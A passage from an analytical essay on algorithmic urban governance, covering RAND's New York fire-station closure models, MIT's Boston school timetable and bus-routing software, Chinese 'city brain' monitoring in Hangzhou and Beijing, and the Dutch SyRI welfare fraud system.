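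They also criticise the travel-time experiment. Crews timed about 2,000 trips, but only 15 units took part. Eleven were in Lower Manhattan, none was in the Bronx, and none was an engine. Wolfe replies that engines lacked odometers precise enough for the study, and that the researchers had spared the busiest companies the extra work. These are good reasons for the choice, but the sample was still unrepresentative.

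Some of the timings were unreliable as well. Green and Kolesar recall firefighters throwing stopwatches against firehouse walls. Firefighters later told Flood they had often not taken the timings seriously, according to *What the New York City Fire Epidemic Can Teach Today's Analysts*, a review by an analyst who trained at RAND's graduate school. Some hoped slow times would bring more resources, while others feared being punished for them. Wolfe says the researchers removed faulty times.

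Another dispute concerns traffic. Kolesar, Walker and Hausner (1975), in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, found that local traffic and the hour of day had only minor effects on average speed. Flood takes this to mean that RAND ignored traffic. Wolfe quotes a project report in which speeds were about 20% lower between 8 and 9 in the morning. The team had therefore measured an effect, but a 20% drop in speed makes a trip 25% longer, which is a significant delay for someone in a burning building.

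The critics make mistakes too. Wallace and Wallace accuse RAND of wrongly assuming that two engines went to each alarm, and say the standard was three until late 1974. But in *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), a federal case about the first closures, both sides stated that the city had reduced the number to two in August 1972.

Green and Kolesar report that researchers confirmed RAND's travel-time model in other cities, and *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*, a University of Tennessee guide, notes that ISO, which rates local fire protection, uses RAND's travel-time equation. However, a model can predict travel times accurately and still be a poor basis for deciding closures. RAND's model covers the journey only as far as the street alarm box, and Wallace and Wallace estimate that crews needed another two to ten minutes to get water on the fire, and longer in crowded tenements. They also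 object that RAND's regions were so large and varied that an average could hide the worst-served streets.

The reviewer who trained at RAND asks whether better data would have led to different closures. Flood shows that some details were wrong, but not that correcting them would have changed which companies the city closed.

### Did the closures cause the fires?

Penguin Random House's page for *The Fires*, Flood's book, overstates the role of RAND's model when it claims that fires displaced more than 600,000 people, "all based on RAND's computer model". Wallace and Wallace themselves date the contagious spread of fires to 1968, four years before the first closures. Landlords were already abandoning buildings by then. The RAND-trained reviewer was surprised that the models play such a small part in the book itself, alongside budget cuts, fewer inspections and arson.

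According to fire department figures cited by Wolfe, fires in Bronx buildings rose 28%, from 10,937 in 1969 to 13,996 in 1976, then fell to 10,054 in 1978. Civilian fire deaths across the city peaked at 310 in 1970, before the closures, and numbered 289 in 1976. These figures are evidence against the claim that the closures made fires and deaths rise continuously, but they do not rule out harm from the closures, because the city was losing residents and districts that had already burned had fewer buildings left to catch fire.

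The closures could still have done more harm than the model predicted. The formula uses a fixed time for each alarm, but a fire that has longer to grow keeps companies busy for longer, so fewer are free for the next alarm. In the earlier example, a closure left seven companies free instead of eight and lengthened the average distance by 7%. If larger fires then kept one more company busy, only six would be free, and the increase would be 15% instead. Wallace and Wallace argue that such delays helped fires to spread through whole neighbourhoods.

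The effects of the closures are also hard to separate from those of other changes. In 1975 the city reduced crews from five firefighters to four on engines and from six to five on ladder trucks, according to Thomson. The cuts appear to have removed protection from places that badly needed it, and they probably made some fires worse. No one knows how many homes would have survived without them.

### Who could contest the model

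Residents had two weeks to challenge the first closures, which the city announced on 8 November 1972 to take effect on the 22nd. A group of residents that included Michael Maye, the president of the firefighters' union, sued on the 17th, and the judge heard the case on the 21st. Five of the seven companies due to move were in poor minority areas, as were two of the six due to disband. The plan would cut the number of engines in Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant from 72 to 67. The judge accepted that the plaintiffs had raised a substantial question about equal protection, but refused to stop the plan, partly because they had little data on what each change would do. Unlike the department, the plaintiffs had no model for predicting such effects.

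The second case, *Towns v. Beame*, concerned eight closures in December 1974. Witnesses testified that seven of the eight areas were at least 90% minority. The judge doubted this but assumed it for the sake of argument, so the city had to show that it had used racially neutral criteria. It did so with RAND's reports, O'Hagan's affidavit and testimony from Chief Homer Bishop, who also co-wrote the project's 1975 paper. The judge ruled for the city the day before the closures and called their location "a fortuitous circumstance resulting from the application of the empirical data". But a department that looks for unusually fast response times is likely to find them where earlier officials put the most companies, often in poor districts with many fires. The court did not examine whether response time was the right target, because it considered that a matter for elected politicians.

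Politicians had some control over the project, since the City Council had to approve RAND's contracts and soon demanded a say in its research. But Wallace and Wallace say the fire department won over several minority politicians by promising that new voice alarm boxes would make up for the lost companies. They also say officials presented the models as too complicated for citizens to understand, although the hardest operation in them was a square root. People were at a disadvantage because they could not easily check what officials told them, as at Arnstein's playground meeting in Providence.

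Scholars were already questioning the use of computer models in city planning. The best-known critique, "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973) by the planner Douglass Lee, mainly targeted programs meant to simulate land use, housing and transport across whole metropolitan areas. Lee argued that they were designed to do too much at once, needed too much data, gave results too coarse for real decisions and were too complicated for users to follow. He recommended simple, transparent models built around a specific problem. The firehouse models largely fit that description, but Wallace and Wallace attacked them for nearly the opposite fault, leaving too much out. Omissions are easier to find in a simple model, but only for people who have the time and the documents to look.

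Wallace and Wallace gained access to RAND's reports in 1973 and campaigned against the closures. They took their criticisms to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which was promoting the models to other cities. A HUD official replied in 1976 that the proper place to challenge scientific quality was among "technical and scientific peers". The journal *Management Science* published an exchange between the two sides in 1980, more than seven years after the first closures. Wallace and Wallace (1980), in *Rand-HUD Fire Models*, questioned the competence and professional responsibility of the RAND-HUD team. Chaiken, Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues (1980), in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, replied that the critics were repeating old allegations in answer to a paper that barely mentioned New York.

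## Boston's computer-made school timetable

In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote software for Boston Public Schools that redrew the school bus routes and proposed new start times for the city's 125 schools. The district adopted the routes but withdrew the start times after two weeks of protest, although it had surveyed thousands of parents and the plan would have spread early starts far more evenly between racial groups. Boston's parents had much more power than the New Yorkers who lost their fire companies. They mostly disputed the program's goals rather than whether it worked.

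### One bus and three schools

Most Boston schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus could serve up to three of them each morning. Planning routes for 646 buses by hand took ten people more than 3,000 hours, according to *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools* (2019), a profile by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research.

Suppose one bus serves a high school with 500 students and two elementary schools, Elm with 300 pupils and Fir with 200. Each run takes an hour, so the bus can arrive at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The high school has the first slot, Elm the second and Fir the third. The city now wants the teenagers to start at 8:30, but the bus brings Elm's pupils then. Either Elm moves to 7:30, or Elm moves to 9:30 and Fir moves to 7:30. The city can keep both elementary schools' start times only if it pays for a second bus.

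Boston had to solve this problem for its own schools and for more than 80 private and charter schools whose pupils it also transported. Its timetable dated from 1990. That year's policy required groups of schools to rotate through the three start times every five years, but nobody enforced it. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00, partly because nearly half of the district's schools had recently lengthened their day by 40 minutes, as Boston.com explained in *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*.

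### Building the routes

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the MIT team's method. The program first assigns every pupil to a stop within an acceptable walking distance, using as few stops as it can. It then plans trips for one school at a time. Starting from a random stop, it keeps adding whichever stop lengthens the trip least, until the bus is full or the ride would be too long. It repeats this many times and selects a combination of trips that covers every stop.

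The program keeps several sets of routes for each school. One set might use three buses with short rides, and another two buses with long ones. The three-bus set may require fewer buses across the district, because a bus that finishes a short trip early can go on to another school. The program compares the sets across the whole district, chooses one for each school, and then draws up a daily itinerary for each bus. On invented districts, considering two sets per school instead of one reduced the number of buses by 20%.

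### Choosing the start times

There were far too many possible timetables for the program to work out full bus routes for each one, so the team estimated transport costs by scoring pairs of trips. A pair scores best if a bus can begin the second trip as soon as it finishes the first, and the score worsens steadily as the wait grows. Adding up the scores for all pairs gives a rough cost for any timetable.

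The program then improves a timetable by repeatedly picking one or more schools at random and finding the best times for them while leaving the others unchanged. It stops when it finds no further improvement. At that point, changing any single school's times would not improve the total score. An official could truthfully tell parents this, but it would not answer those who think the score measures the wrong things.

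The score is the objective function, here a weighted sum of costs:

total cost = w₁ × transport cost + w₂ × early high school starts + w₃ × late elementary finishes + …

Bertsimas and colleagues state that the school district set the objectives and their weights. After consulting residents, it settled on four main priorities: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and transport savings to spend in classrooms. The district also wanted to achieve these equitably. The model can account for equity by penalising the squared difference between two groups' average scores, so a large gap is penalised much more than a small one. Fixed constraints can rule out some timetables, such as those that would let out large neighbouring high schools at the same time and overcrowd nearby transit stops.

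The team also explored an objective that penalised changes from the current times, but stability was not one of the district's four priorities. The three-school example shows how much such a penalty can matter. Suppose the program scores each timetable by adding one point for every high school student who starts before 8:00, one for every elementary pupil who starts at 9:30 and therefore finishes after 4:00, and *s* points per pupil for each hour a school's start time moves. It then chooses the timetable with the lowest total.

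| High school / Elm / Fir | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 / 8:30 / 9:30 (no change) | 700 | 700 | **700** |
| 8:30 / 7:30 / 9:30 | 280 | **600** | 1,000 |
| 9:30 / 8:30 / 7:30 | **140** | 700 | 1,400 |

All the timetables use one bus. Each of the three in the table is the best for some value of *s*, and the other three possible timetables are never the best at these weights. Fir's pupils start two hours earlier if disruption counts for little, but if it counts for a lot, nothing changes and the teenagers stay tired. Sleep research can help to establish how much early starts harm teenagers, but how much disruption their younger siblings should accept in return is a political choice, as was New York's decision to judge fire cover by response times.

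Martin acknowledged part of this in MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools*, saying that an algorithm "cannot choose your policy" but will restrict a district to the good options. However, the weights also determine which options count as good. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for Boston, and the district chose a scenario labelled "Optimal", which was optimal only for the priorities and weights used to produce it.

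### What the plan would have changed

The plan gave new start times to 105 of the 125 schools, according to WBUR's *Conflict Erupts Over New BPS Start Times* (2017). The median change was one hour, according to the abstract of *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later.

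The first two rows below come from the MIT team. The third comes from *The algorithm method is a problem*, an opinion article that Karp, a parent, wrote for a local newspaper. The district's figures on race come from WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017).

| | Old timetable | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
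| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| Elementary schools starting at 7:15 | 6 | 29 |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | Just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | Just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | Just under half |

The plan would have closed the racial gap in early elementary school starts by making them more common for every group. The increase was largest for white pupils, but Black and Latino pupils would also have been more likely to start before 8:00. Teenagers would have received most of the benefit. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, published in The Regulatory Review, that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with 39% of white students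 under the old timetable. These figures appear to combine all ages, which would explain why they look so much better than those for elementary pupils.

The old timetable also favoured richer neighbourhoods. Bertsimas and colleagues found that elementary schools tended to start later in wealthier areas, with a correlation of 0.78 between a neighbourhood's median household income and its average start time. Economically disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. The district's analysis of the plan found no link between the time changes and race or socioeconomic status, but this did not mean that rich and poor families could cope equally well with the changes.

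Estimates of the savings varied. The abstract gives $12 million a year on top of what the new routes had already saved, while the MIT team's paper gives up to $18 million to reinvest in classrooms. The Dorchester Reporter (2017) reported that the estimate given at a public meeting was $5 million to $10 million for the routes and times together.

### From survey to withdrawal

The district began its survey in the autumn of 2016, asking parents and staff to rate every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale from 1 to 7. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the district's governing School Committee, reports answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular. But at one large elementary school, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it.

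The MIT team turned the answers into a satisfaction score, and the district chose to count parents' preferences twice as much as staff's. Each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils also had lower response rates. The district therefore stopped trying to maximise satisfaction and focused on its broader priorities.

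On 6 December 2017 the School Committee voted unanimously for a policy requiring future timetables to optimise those priorities. Families first saw the times for individual schools the following evening. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that their method lets leaders follow "an objective standard agreed upon by the community". Residents had supported several broad aims at meetings, but this did not mean they had agreed on how much each should count.

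About 42% of the Henderson School's 852 students had special needs. The district had promised to give such schools priority, yet the plan moved the Henderson's opening from 8:30 to 7:15. One student, a three-year-old with a feeding tube, already needed almost two hours to get ready, her father told WBUR in *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back*. Officials replied that early buses were more reliable. A weighted objective can improve times for special-needs schools on average and still give one of them a time its families dread, so only a constraint would have protected every such school. The district's website suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but offered no way to have a single school's time recalculated.

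More than 80 people signed up to speak against the plan at a School Committee meeting on 13 December, and nearly 9,000 signed a petition. Michelle Wu, the president of the City Council, said no school's time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next, and threatened to vote against the district's budget. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, paused the plan and held ten public meetings. On 22 December he withdrew it, writing that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", as WGBH reported.

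### Why parents rejected the plan

The survey included the question, "How do you feel about the following start times?" A parent could give 8:15 the top mark without learning that it might require more buses or force another school to open at 7:15. Officials could not learn from the answers whether that parent would accept an earlier start in return for more classroom funding or more sleep for teenagers. The presentation to the School Committee had a section on trade-offs, but Goodman writes in The Regulatory Review that the consultations did not explain how family schedules would change and gave parents no chance to experiment with the model.

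Explaining the new schedule better might not have won over the parents who protested, although Joichi Ito, an MIT professor whom Goodman quotes, thought most people would have judged it better overall if they had understood its aims. Many of these parents already supported later starts for high schools. They objected to how far their own schools' start times had to move, which suggests that they wanted a different balance between the aims. Before the program ran, letting residents help decide how much weight to give each aim would have shown whether such a balance existed.

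A less flattering explanation is that organised, privileged parents blocked a fairer timetable. The MIT team noticed that most critics at the 13 December meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, and WGBH described the parents Chang addressed as mostly white. According to K-12 Dive, Bertsimas later said it is "hard to see the big picture" when your own children lose out. Withdrawing the timetable also left the old inequalities in place.

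The opposition was much broader than this. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other organisations argued that the plan would hurt families of colour most, because parents of colour more often had low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. A single mother told a public meeting that her five-year-old would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30 and finish at 1:15, so she would have to pay for care until 6:00. The district's four priorities did not include that cost. The plan's fairer distribution of early starts may not have led to a fairer distribution of the hardship they caused.

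The program also drew attention to an old racial inequality in start times. Anyone with the start times and enrolment records could have found it, but the district had never been able to calculate what the alternatives would cost. The MIT team found a timetable that needed 450 buses instead of the 650 used in 2016–17. After that, officials could no longer say that the existing times were the only ones the city could afford. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) concluded that the algorithm "made the choices stark". But parents heard about the old inequality mainly when Chang used it to defend times they had already received.

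The failure to ask about trade-offs probably explains more of the opposition than privilege does, since poorer families and civil rights groups objected too. The case is also evidence against the simple claim that algorithms deprive citizens of influence, because parents stopped the plan in 15 days and the team had put its routing code online. But parents could only block the timetable as a whole, and they did not get a better one.

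### The bus routes that Boston kept

The new bus routes had come into use a few months earlier, with far less trouble. They cut the fleet by about 7%, or 50 buses, and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes, and Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) reports that children did not have to walk further to their stops. The routing program kept the existing start times, so it could save money without changing when families had to get up or collect their children. It also limited walking distances and ride times, so it could not save buses by making children walk much further or ride much longer.

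In 2019 a new superintendent, Brenda Cassellius, raised concerns about persistently late buses and promised a full review of school transport, according to MuckRock. It is unclear how far the new bus routes caused the delays. The routing program used fixed estimates of travel time, with a margin for traffic, and the MIT team acknowledged that some buses would always be late.

Boston's program found routes that needed only 530 buses, an 18% reduction, but the district removed fewer than half of the surplus buses in the first year to ease the transition. Jefferson County Public Schools in Kentucky used a company's AI routing system to cut its bus routes by about 18% all at once in 2023, from 730 to 600. *AI bus route fail* (2023), a blog post, quotes a report that called the result a "transportation disaster". The post blames the decision to cut so many routes more than the AI.

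## City-wide monitoring in Hangzhou and Beijing

Hangzhou, an eastern Chinese city of more than nine million people, asked the technology company Alibaba for help with its traffic in April 2016 and launched China's first city brain that October. A city brain produces a constant stream of small instructions, such as a longer green light at one junction or a patrol for one street, so residents, unlike people in New York and Boston, have no published plan to oppose. Researchers have found the Hangzhou system to be less powerful than both its promoters and its fiercest critics describe.

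### From a camera to an instruction

Tsai, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Urban management in authoritarian China*, draw on official documents and on interviews with ten local officials and three scholars between 2020 and 2022. They describe five steps:

1. The city's leaders set up a group, headed by the mayor or the local Communist Party secretary, to run the project and its "big data bureau".
2. The bureau collects raw data from departments and districts.
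3. It puts the data in a shared government database.
4. The city brain's programs turn the data into information that a department can use, such as the speed of traffic on each main road.
5. Special teams drawn from several departments use this information to direct officials.

Much of the data is video. *City brain*, the developers' own account, describes a system that recognises what is in the images, predicts what will happen and then intervenes. If two cars collide on a main road, for example, a program detects the crash and sends an alert to a police officer's phone. *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city* (Caprotti and Liu, 2020) reports that 200 traffic officers were receiving orders this way by 2018, without a dispatcher. Nobody has to approve the alert before it is sent, though the officer who arrives can see whether there has been a crash. The program changes the timing of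 traffic lights by itself.

Alibaba trained the program to recognise 12 kinds of incident, including jaywalking. The program reported more than 2,500 incidents a day, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. If that means 95% of the reports were correct, about 125 a day were wrong. A taxi driver told Caprotti and Liu that a camera could record a driver as "rude" just because someone was walking around the car at a certain point. The penalty was three licence points and a fine of 100 yuan.

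The system also depends on much human work. In early 2020 one Hangzhou district sent out more than 1,500 volunteers a day to look for travellers from Hubei, the province where Covid-19 first broke out. One volunteer heard about a hotel guest with symptoms and reported him through a phone app. Alibaba's commercial data was less useful than the city had hoped because it needed so much processing. Interviewees told Tsai and colleagues that most of the system's data came from the government's own departments and affiliated bodies.

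Programmers also need officials to tell them what problem to solve. The transport department wanted to reduce rush-hour congestion, a goal specific enough to program. Seven of its employees worked on the design, and one told Caprotti and Liu that the department had requested many of the figures the system produced. Officials therefore kept some control over what the software measured, while residents had no comparable role.

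### The traffic results

The evidence that Hangzhou's traffic improved comes mostly from the city, Alibaba and state media, and the figures do not all measure the same thing. Shine's *Brainpower to tackle city traffic headache* reports that in the first trial, in Xiaoshan district, speeds rose by about 3% on average and by up to 11% on some roads. In December 2017 China Daily gave 11% as the increase for the whole district. The system may have improved in the meantime, or someone may have misreported the highest figure as the average.

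Alibaba's best-known figure is a 15.3% increase in average speed. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* specifies that this applies to roads at the 128 junctions where the system controlled the lights. Even after the system expanded to 1,300 traffic lights in 2018, it covered only about a quarter of the junctions in three districts. Faster traffic on these roads could also mean longer queues elsewhere, because giving a main road more green time makes drivers on side streets and pedestrians at the crossing wait longer. The main road's average speed does not include their delay. Caprotti and Liu argue more broadly that the published measures cover technical efficiency over days or weeks and leave out wider social and economic effects.

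Promoters also cite congestion rankings. Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* reports that Hangzhou went from the fifth most congested city in China in 2016 to 57th in 2018, and gives City Brain much of the credit. China Daily (2018) reports a drop from the top three in 2015 to 48th within a year of the pilot. Shine cites a 2015 report by the navigation company TomTom that put the city fifth in China and 30th in the world. The World Economic Forum's *These are the most congested cities in the world* (2017) reproduces a TomTom list that puts it 16th in the world. A city's rank can improve because other cities get worse, or because the index adds new ones. TomTom also estimated that congestion added 43% to journey times in Hangzhou, and later figures for the same measure would be much better evidence than the rankings.

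Even a real improvement might have had other causes, such as the metro lines Hangzhou was building during the same years. Gu, Jiang and colleagues studied 45 subway launches in China in *Subways and Road Congestion* and found that rush-hour speeds on nearby roads rose by about 4% in the first year, more than the average gain in the first Xiaoshan trial. The city could isolate the effect of the new light timings by alternating them with the old ones from week to week and comparing journey times across the whole district.

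The claim that ambulances arrive faster is more plausible, since the program can turn the lights green along their route. Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain* says that emergency vehicles in Xiaoshan arrived seven minutes sooner, in half the previous time, although this too is the company's own figure. Tsai and colleagues repeat a much less plausible claim from the *People's Daily*, that Hangzhou needed 150,000 traffic police on duty every day before 2016. That would have been about one officer for every 60 residents.

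Reports from international bodies are not always independent either. A report on AI and cities by UN-Habitat (2026), the United Nations agency for cities, has a preface by a co-founder of City Brain. The Chinese edition, *未来城市顾问展望2025* by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), lists Wang Jian, the Alibaba executive behind the project, as its main author, and several Hangzhou agencies among those that contributed case studies. Wang Jian said at City Brain's launch that Hangzhou would not need traditional traffic control by 2022, but Tsai and colleagues describe the police still deploying officers to busy places. Newer evidence has similar weaknesses. In Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026), the police report that an AI model raised speeds by 12.9%, again at the junctions where they had installed it.

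Less is known about Hangzhou's use of language models. Envisioning's *Hangzhou City Brain 3.0*, an entry in an online technology guide, says the city added the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in April 2025. It calls this version 3.0, but Caprotti and Liu use that name for an upgrade from June 2020, so the entry is weak evidence even for the date. The use of language models to answer residents' questions is better documented. Ni, in an article for a Chinese business school, reports that Beijing's public question-answering service handles more than 100 queries an hour with 94% accuracy. A language model has far less influence when it answers a question about a permit than when it helps decide where police should go.

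### What officials do with the information

The same information can lead to different actions depending on how the city judges its officials. Chinese officials receive annual appraisals that affect their chances of promotion, and maintaining social stability is a "hard target", which they must meet. Tsai and colleagues argue that this is why Hangzhou's officials used the city brain most actively for disease control and policing. Both had their own special teams, while a single general team handled school attendance, jobs, utilities, grants and welfare.

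Officials with limited time have good reason to look at traffic accident alerts first. A victim's family may protest outside the police station if the ambulance is slow or compensation goes unpaid, and local governments must report serious accidents to the province within two hours. But thousands of people who each lose an hour to an inefficient office are unlikely to demonstrate. Hangzhou also treats data collection as a target. It counts how much data each of its 101 departments and localities uploads, and the mayor criticises the heads of those that send too little. This rewards departments and localities for uploading more data, whether or not anybody needs it.

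Tsai and colleagues give weaker evidence for neglect than for the incentives. Elsewhere in the chapter they list special teams for health care, cultural tourism and environmental protection, which are hard to reconcile with a single general team. They also describe a useful welfare service in which the city monitors the electricity use of more than 350 elderly people who live alone and alerts social workers to visit if it drops sharply. Tsai and colleagues suggest that officials may still be thinking of public order, because a death through neglect could cause protests. That may be true, but it is difficult to disprove, because almost any good service could prevent a protest. They also warn that many interviewees were reluctant to discuss stability and that prosperous Hangzhou may not be typical.

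The clearest reported abuse took place in Zhengzhou, in central China. During the pandemic, people needed a phone-based health code to travel or enter public places, and a red code meant staying at home. When a bank there got into financial trouble in June 2022, officials feared that customers would rush to withdraw their money, so they turned all the customers' codes red. The false results came from the officials, not from an error in the software. Whether human oversight works well therefore depends on the aims of the people who exercise it. In New York, fire chiefs had overruled the model to protect firehouses near hospitals.

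Zhengzhou had also collected plenty of data through years of using smart-city technology, but when torrential rain fell in July 2021, its monitoring and flood-control systems performed poorly and many people died. Tsai and colleagues blame poor information flow between departments, the problem that city brains are supposed to solve.

### Haidian and the meaning of 90%

Haidian, a district of Beijing with about 3 million people, has a city brain that makes predictions about traffic, environmental risks and public security. It receives data from over 14,000 cameras and 20,000 environmental sensors, according to Trinity College Dublin's *New research outlines pitfalls of posthuman, AI governance* (2025), which announced a study by the geographers Federico Cugurullo and Ying Xu. Flood warnings can lead the district to reinforce riverbanks and improve drains, and crime warnings can lead police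 to go to an area before anything has happened. Cugurullo and Xu found that the predictions' accuracy ranged from 60% to 90%.

Even a 90% accuracy rate gives officials little basis for deciding how far to trust an alarm. Suppose the system makes a daily prediction for each of several areas, 1,000 predictions in all, and an incident occurs in 20 cases. If the system is right 90% of the time whether or not there is an incident, it predicts 18 of the 20. It also raises false alarms in 10% of the 980 cases without an incident, or 98 times. Only 18 of the 116 alarms the police receive are correct.

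| | Right 90% of the time | Right 60% of the time | Never raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents predicted | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Incidents missed | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| False alarms | 98 | 392 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 16% | 3% | None raised |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 60% | 98% |

Because incidents are rare, a program that never raises an alarm has the highest accuracy, even though it is useless. But for common events, the same 90% means that most alarms are correct. If traffic jams occur in 500 of 1,000 cases, the system raises 500 alarms and 450 of them are correct. Officials therefore cannot tell from a single range for floods, traffic and crime how often each kind of alarm is right or how many incidents the system misses, which is what they most need to know.

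The harm a mistake causes also matters. A false flood alarm may waste an engineer's afternoon, which is acceptable if the other alarms save lives. In predictive policing, some errors are missed crimes, and a patrol sent to a quiet street may only walk along it, so Cugurullo goes too far in saying that any error means police will target an innocent person. The danger is that officers sent to a street where they expect a crime will treat the people they meet there as suspects.

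Police responses can also distort the accuracy figure. If a patrol deters a burglary, a correct prediction looks false. If officers find minor offences they would otherwise have missed, a poor prediction may look correct, and the new records may lead the program to send officers back to the same area. To measure accuracy properly, the district would have to leave some predictions unused and compare them with what happened in those areas.

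### AI urbanism and the loss of reasons

Cugurullo and colleagues use the term "AI urbanism" for city life, government and planning influenced by AI. They contrast it with the earlier "smart city", whose sensors mainly counted things. Urban AI explains why things happen, predicts what will happen next and makes some decisions independently. They warn that people lose whatever autonomy machines gain.

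Hangzhou's traffic lights fit only part of this description. The program chooses the timings, but officials chose many of the figures it uses. The zero-sum claim is also doubtful. Drivers did not set the lights before 2016, so handing the timings to software took discretion from the traffic authorities, not from drivers.

In *When AIs become oracles* (2025), Cugurullo and Xu apply these ideas to policymaking. They describe city brains as generative AI that uses language models to produce visions of a city's future, which officials turn into policy. If nobody can explain why the model produced a particular vision, officials cannot fully explain the policy either, and nobody can hold them to account for their reasons. As AI manages more of a city, it may also marginalise citizens. Caprotti and Liu saw something similar in Hangzhou, where residents mostly supplied data through everyday activities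 such as driving and using their phones, and had few ways to influence the system.

The loss of reasons matters less when officials can check other evidence. Before reinforcing a riverbank, engineers can inspect it and study past floods, so they can justify the work even if the warning came from an opaque model. An officer sent to a street because a crime is expected there that evening has much less time and may find nothing to inspect. The argument about language models applies to only part of what city brains do, since Hangzhou's system was recognising vehicles and timing traffic lights years before such models were in common use.

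Cugurullo and Xu develop a critical theory grounded in one project, which they describe as still under development. The cameras, the uses and the range of accuracy are findings about Haidian. The loss of transparency and the marginalisation of citizens are dangers they identify through their theory, and one unfinished project cannot establish how often these occur. *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in Anticipatory Urban Governance* (Xu, Cugurullo and colleagues, 2025) adds a database of policy texts from Chinese cities and research on a Beijing city brain. Policy texts are good evidence of what governments intend, but governments also use them to advertise. Haidian, for example, has an AI zone to advertise, a 53-square-kilometre area under development where humanoid robots staff convenience stores (People's Daily Online, *How smart is an AI-powered intelligent city pilot zone in Beijing?*,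 2025).

### What residents had before the software

Residents of Chinese cities had little formal influence over urban policy even before city brains were introduced. Tsai and colleagues trace this policy back to national conferences at which party leaders set the tasks for cities. In 1950 the tasks included establishing revolutionary order and collecting taxes. Until the reforms of the 1990s, employers and a household registration system tied most people to fixed communities, which made them easy to supervise. Caprotti and Liu likewise attribute the limited room for citizens' input to China's system of urban management. On this evidence, city brains did not cause residents' exclusion, although they may help to preserve it.

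City-wide monitoring systems have probably increased the government's power over people. The old means of supervision weakened when workers began moving freely between jobs and cities, and digital monitoring restored some of them. During the pandemic, Hangzhou linked the health code to a voluntary citizen card that also served as a bus pass. Passengers whose card showed a high risk of infection could not board.

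Researchers disagree about how far this control extends. Liyanage (2024), in *Tyranny of City Brain*, presents city brains as the governing centre of a repressive surveillance regime. Marvin, While and colleagues (2022), in *Urban AI in China*, found that neither social control nor free-market capitalism neatly explained the projects in Hangzhou and Shanghai, but they relied on a 2019 visit and five interviews. Caprotti and Liu concluded that Hangzhou's system had not so far been "overtly oppressive". They conducted their interviews in 2018, before health codes, mostly with company executives and officials, who had reasons to describe the system favourably. The later abuse in Zhengzhou makes their conclusion seem too reassuring as a general guide, although it does not show that every city brain is used for repression.

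Cities can use the same technology to monitor different things. When Kuala Lumpur bought Alibaba's system in 2018, the Malaysian authorities asked for a version limited to traffic, urban planning and the environment.

Chinese residents do have one informal source of influence, officials' fear of protests. This fear gives an injured driver's family some hope of prompt treatment and compensation. A system that lets officials predict protests could weaken that influence, since they might keep people at home instead of dealing with the complaint. Officials in Zhengzhou tried to keep the bank's customers at home with red codes, which set off mass protests.

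## Welfare fraud scoring in Dutch cities

Dutch authorities have stopped using three algorithmic systems whose only role was to select benefit recipients or applicants for investigation. A court stopped the national system, SyRI, in 2020. Rotterdam suspended a model that ranked benefit recipients, and Amsterdam ended a carefully prepared pilot in 2023. An investigation can do harm even if it finds nothing, because investigators may demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and payments may arrive late. The people affected had stronger means of resistance than residents of Hangzhou, including the courts, requests for public records and an elected city council.

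### SyRI and the Hague judgment

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, combined government records to find possible fraud involving benefits, taxes or employment law. Its legal basis dated from 2014, and officials ran only five projects under it, all in so-called problem districts. The judgment that ended it, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes how a project worked:

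1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax office, asked the social affairs minister to run a project.
2. A data agency combined their records and replaced names and addresses with codes. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts and education.
3. A program compared the coded records with a list of risk indicators. Each indicator that applied added points, and rarer ones added more.
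4. The agency decoded the cases that scored above a cut-off and passed them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate.
5. The analysts chose which people deserved a risk report, which the public bodies could use for up to 20 months.

The government published few examples of suspicious patterns. In one of them, a person with several lock-up garages in the same neighbourhood registered multiple vehicles within a short time.

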